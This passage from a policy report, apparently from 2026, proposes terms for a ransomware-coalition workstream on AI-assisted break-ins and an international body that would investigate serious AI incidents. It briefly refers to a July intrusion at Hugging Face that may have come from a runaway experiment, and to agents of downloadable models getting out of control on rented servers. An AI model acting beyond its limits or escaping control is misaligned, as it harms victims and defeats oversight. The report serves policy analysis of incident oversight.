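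The scores also don't measure whether governments want to act. At the Security Council in September, the British foreign secretary called for more protection against AI accidents. The American representative, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, said the speed of progress was no reason to pause, and Russia's said states should decide on controls nationally. Two weeks earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the United States could not pause because China would not, according to Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

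The American government's support for its own testing institute has also been unsteady. Asia Society writes that in April 2026 the White House pushed out the institute's new head four days into the job. In June, officials reportedly told the institute to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

The incident investigator would lose the most if the United States stayed out. Its coverage would be below 30%, its membership score would fall to 0, and its total would fall to 6, level with the two existing candidates. Its real value would fall further, because the records of an incident like July's would be in a country it could not enter. The ransomware coalition, by contrast, has already held a summit with hardly any Americans present.

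### Terms for a workstream on AI-assisted break-ins

The ransomware coalition's 2023 plan to use AI to trace payments named no lead country and has no known results. Written terms could prevent this from happening again.

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Scope | Break-ins in which criminals use AI agents, and the sale of stolen access to AI models. Attacks by governments are excluded. If no person directed the agents, the case goes to whichever body investigates AI incidents. |
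| Output | A one-page warning form that every member accepts, within three months. After that, an unannounced practice warning every quarter, with response times reported to all members. |
| Leads | Two named governments, at least one of them from the steering committee. |
| Technical advice | AI institutes in member countries, starting with Britain's, which check what a captured tool can do. |
| Observers | Companies on the existing Private Sector Advisory Panel, AI developers whose models turn up in attacks, and the leaders of the UN mechanism's group on emerging threats. Observers see warnings but have no vote. |
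| Money | The two leads pay for three full-time staff. Work starts only after they have pledged the money in writing. |
| Review | The workstream ends after 18 months unless members vote to renew it. |
| Transfer | If more than half of the attacks reported in a year run through countries outside the membership, the leads offer the work to the UN mechanism. |

The transfer clause follows from the weights given to the tests. Membership is the only test on which the UN mechanism could do better than the coalition, so the coalition should hand over the work if the absence of nonmember countries becomes the main obstacle. The leads would need to record the countries involved in each attack, and the form can include a field for this.

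Members have funded side work in a similar way before. Canada paid for the tabletop exercise in Singapore, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Counter Ransomware Initiative Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (2026). Companies can already take part through the advisory panel, which Flores Bustamante and Vish note is led by Canada's public safety ministry and BlackBerry. The panel would need AI developers, though, because a cybersecurity firm can see that an attacker used a model, but only the developer can close the attacker's account.

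An 18-month limit gives the leads a reason to produce the form quickly. Some members will object that it discourages good staff from joining, and it might, but the coalition has never had much permanent staff.

### The smallest adequate new body

The incident investigator needs only a few functions, including maintaining a common definition of an AI incident and a severity scale. Yoshua Bengio, the scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, asked the Security Council for a common definition and shared reporting, and Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast and accurate systems to report and classify incidents. Their requests are nearly the same even though Bengio accuses OpenAI and other AI companies of racing, so incident reporting is a good place to start.

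Developers would have to notify the investigator of serious incidents within, say, 72 hours and preserve the records and a working copy of the model. METR's researchers did not have a working copy of the model in July. Victims should also be able to report incidents, since developers have an incentive to judge that an incident falls just below the threshold.

The investigator could then send a team into the company. One commenter on LessWrong wanted outsiders to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes. The commenter also suggested that legislators make inquiries compulsory for incidents above a set severity. METR had to consider that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again. Compulsory inquiries would largely remove that pressure.

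Investigators should publish in two stages. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for doing this. Investigators would first give the public the basic facts after a short inquiry. In a full investigation, which could take weeks or months, they would trace the behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether the developer's fixes would work. The July investigation did not cover the second stage.

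The investigator would not test models before release, license developers or fine them. National authorities can do those things, and giving the investigator these powers would bring back the objections to global governance that the United States raised in the Security Council.

It might not need a treaty either. Each founding government could pass a law that requires developers on its territory to report and cooperate, and then let joint teams work under that law. Illinois has already passed a law for independent audits of frontier models, starting in January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. But a state law cannot easily give foreign officials access to a company, so the United States would probably need a federal law, and Congress may refuse to pass one.

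The costs look manageable. At the rate METR's team used computing credits, ten investigations a year would cost about $4 million in computing. Experienced people would be harder to find, which is a reason to borrow them from the testing institutes for each investigation.

Such a body might also make talks with Beijing easier. In a post that observers read as setting conditions for the September talks, China's state broadcaster said the United States should first investigate its own companies and open them to outside audits. A body that had already investigated and audited companies in California could reasonably ask to do the same in Hangzhou. China might still refuse, but it could no longer argue that American companies had not been examined first.

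### Gaps and duplication

The three answers send incidents to different forums depending on who or what caused them, but a victim may not know the cause at the start. On 11 July, Hugging Face saw an intruder using stolen passwords and had no quick way to know whether a criminal gang, a government or a runaway experiment was behind it. The ransomware coalition's warning form should therefore also serve as the first report to the investigator, so that a victim has to fill in only one form.

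Contact lists are the clearest duplication. The ransomware coalition has a list, the UN mechanism keeps its own directory, and the US–China channel will need another. Merging them would be difficult, because some governments on one list would not share information with those on another. But Australia co-chairs the ransomware coalition and, with Egypt, leads the UN mechanism's group on emerging threats. Australia could compare the two lists and tell both forums which countries have nobody on duty.

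China is the largest gap. It belongs to neither the ransomware coalition nor the Australia Group, and the investigator's score is not based on it joining. China does take part in the biological weapons treaty, the UN mechanism and the channel to Washington, but none of these can examine a Chinese developer's model.

If someone runs a publicly downloadable model on rented servers and its agents get out of control, the developer doesn't have the records. The investigator would have to get them from the cloud company, so the duty to preserve records should cover cloud companies as well.

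Smaller countries may be left out too. UN DESA's *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance* cites a 2024 count in which 118 countries took part in none of the major AI governance initiatives and seven took part in all. The UN's new panel and Dialogue are supposed to help by reporting on major incidents. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a plan to connect existing initiatives through a "Dialogue of Dialogues" without creating a regulator above them. The investigator could send its reports there, so that a country with no AI institute would at least learn what had happened and which systems to check.
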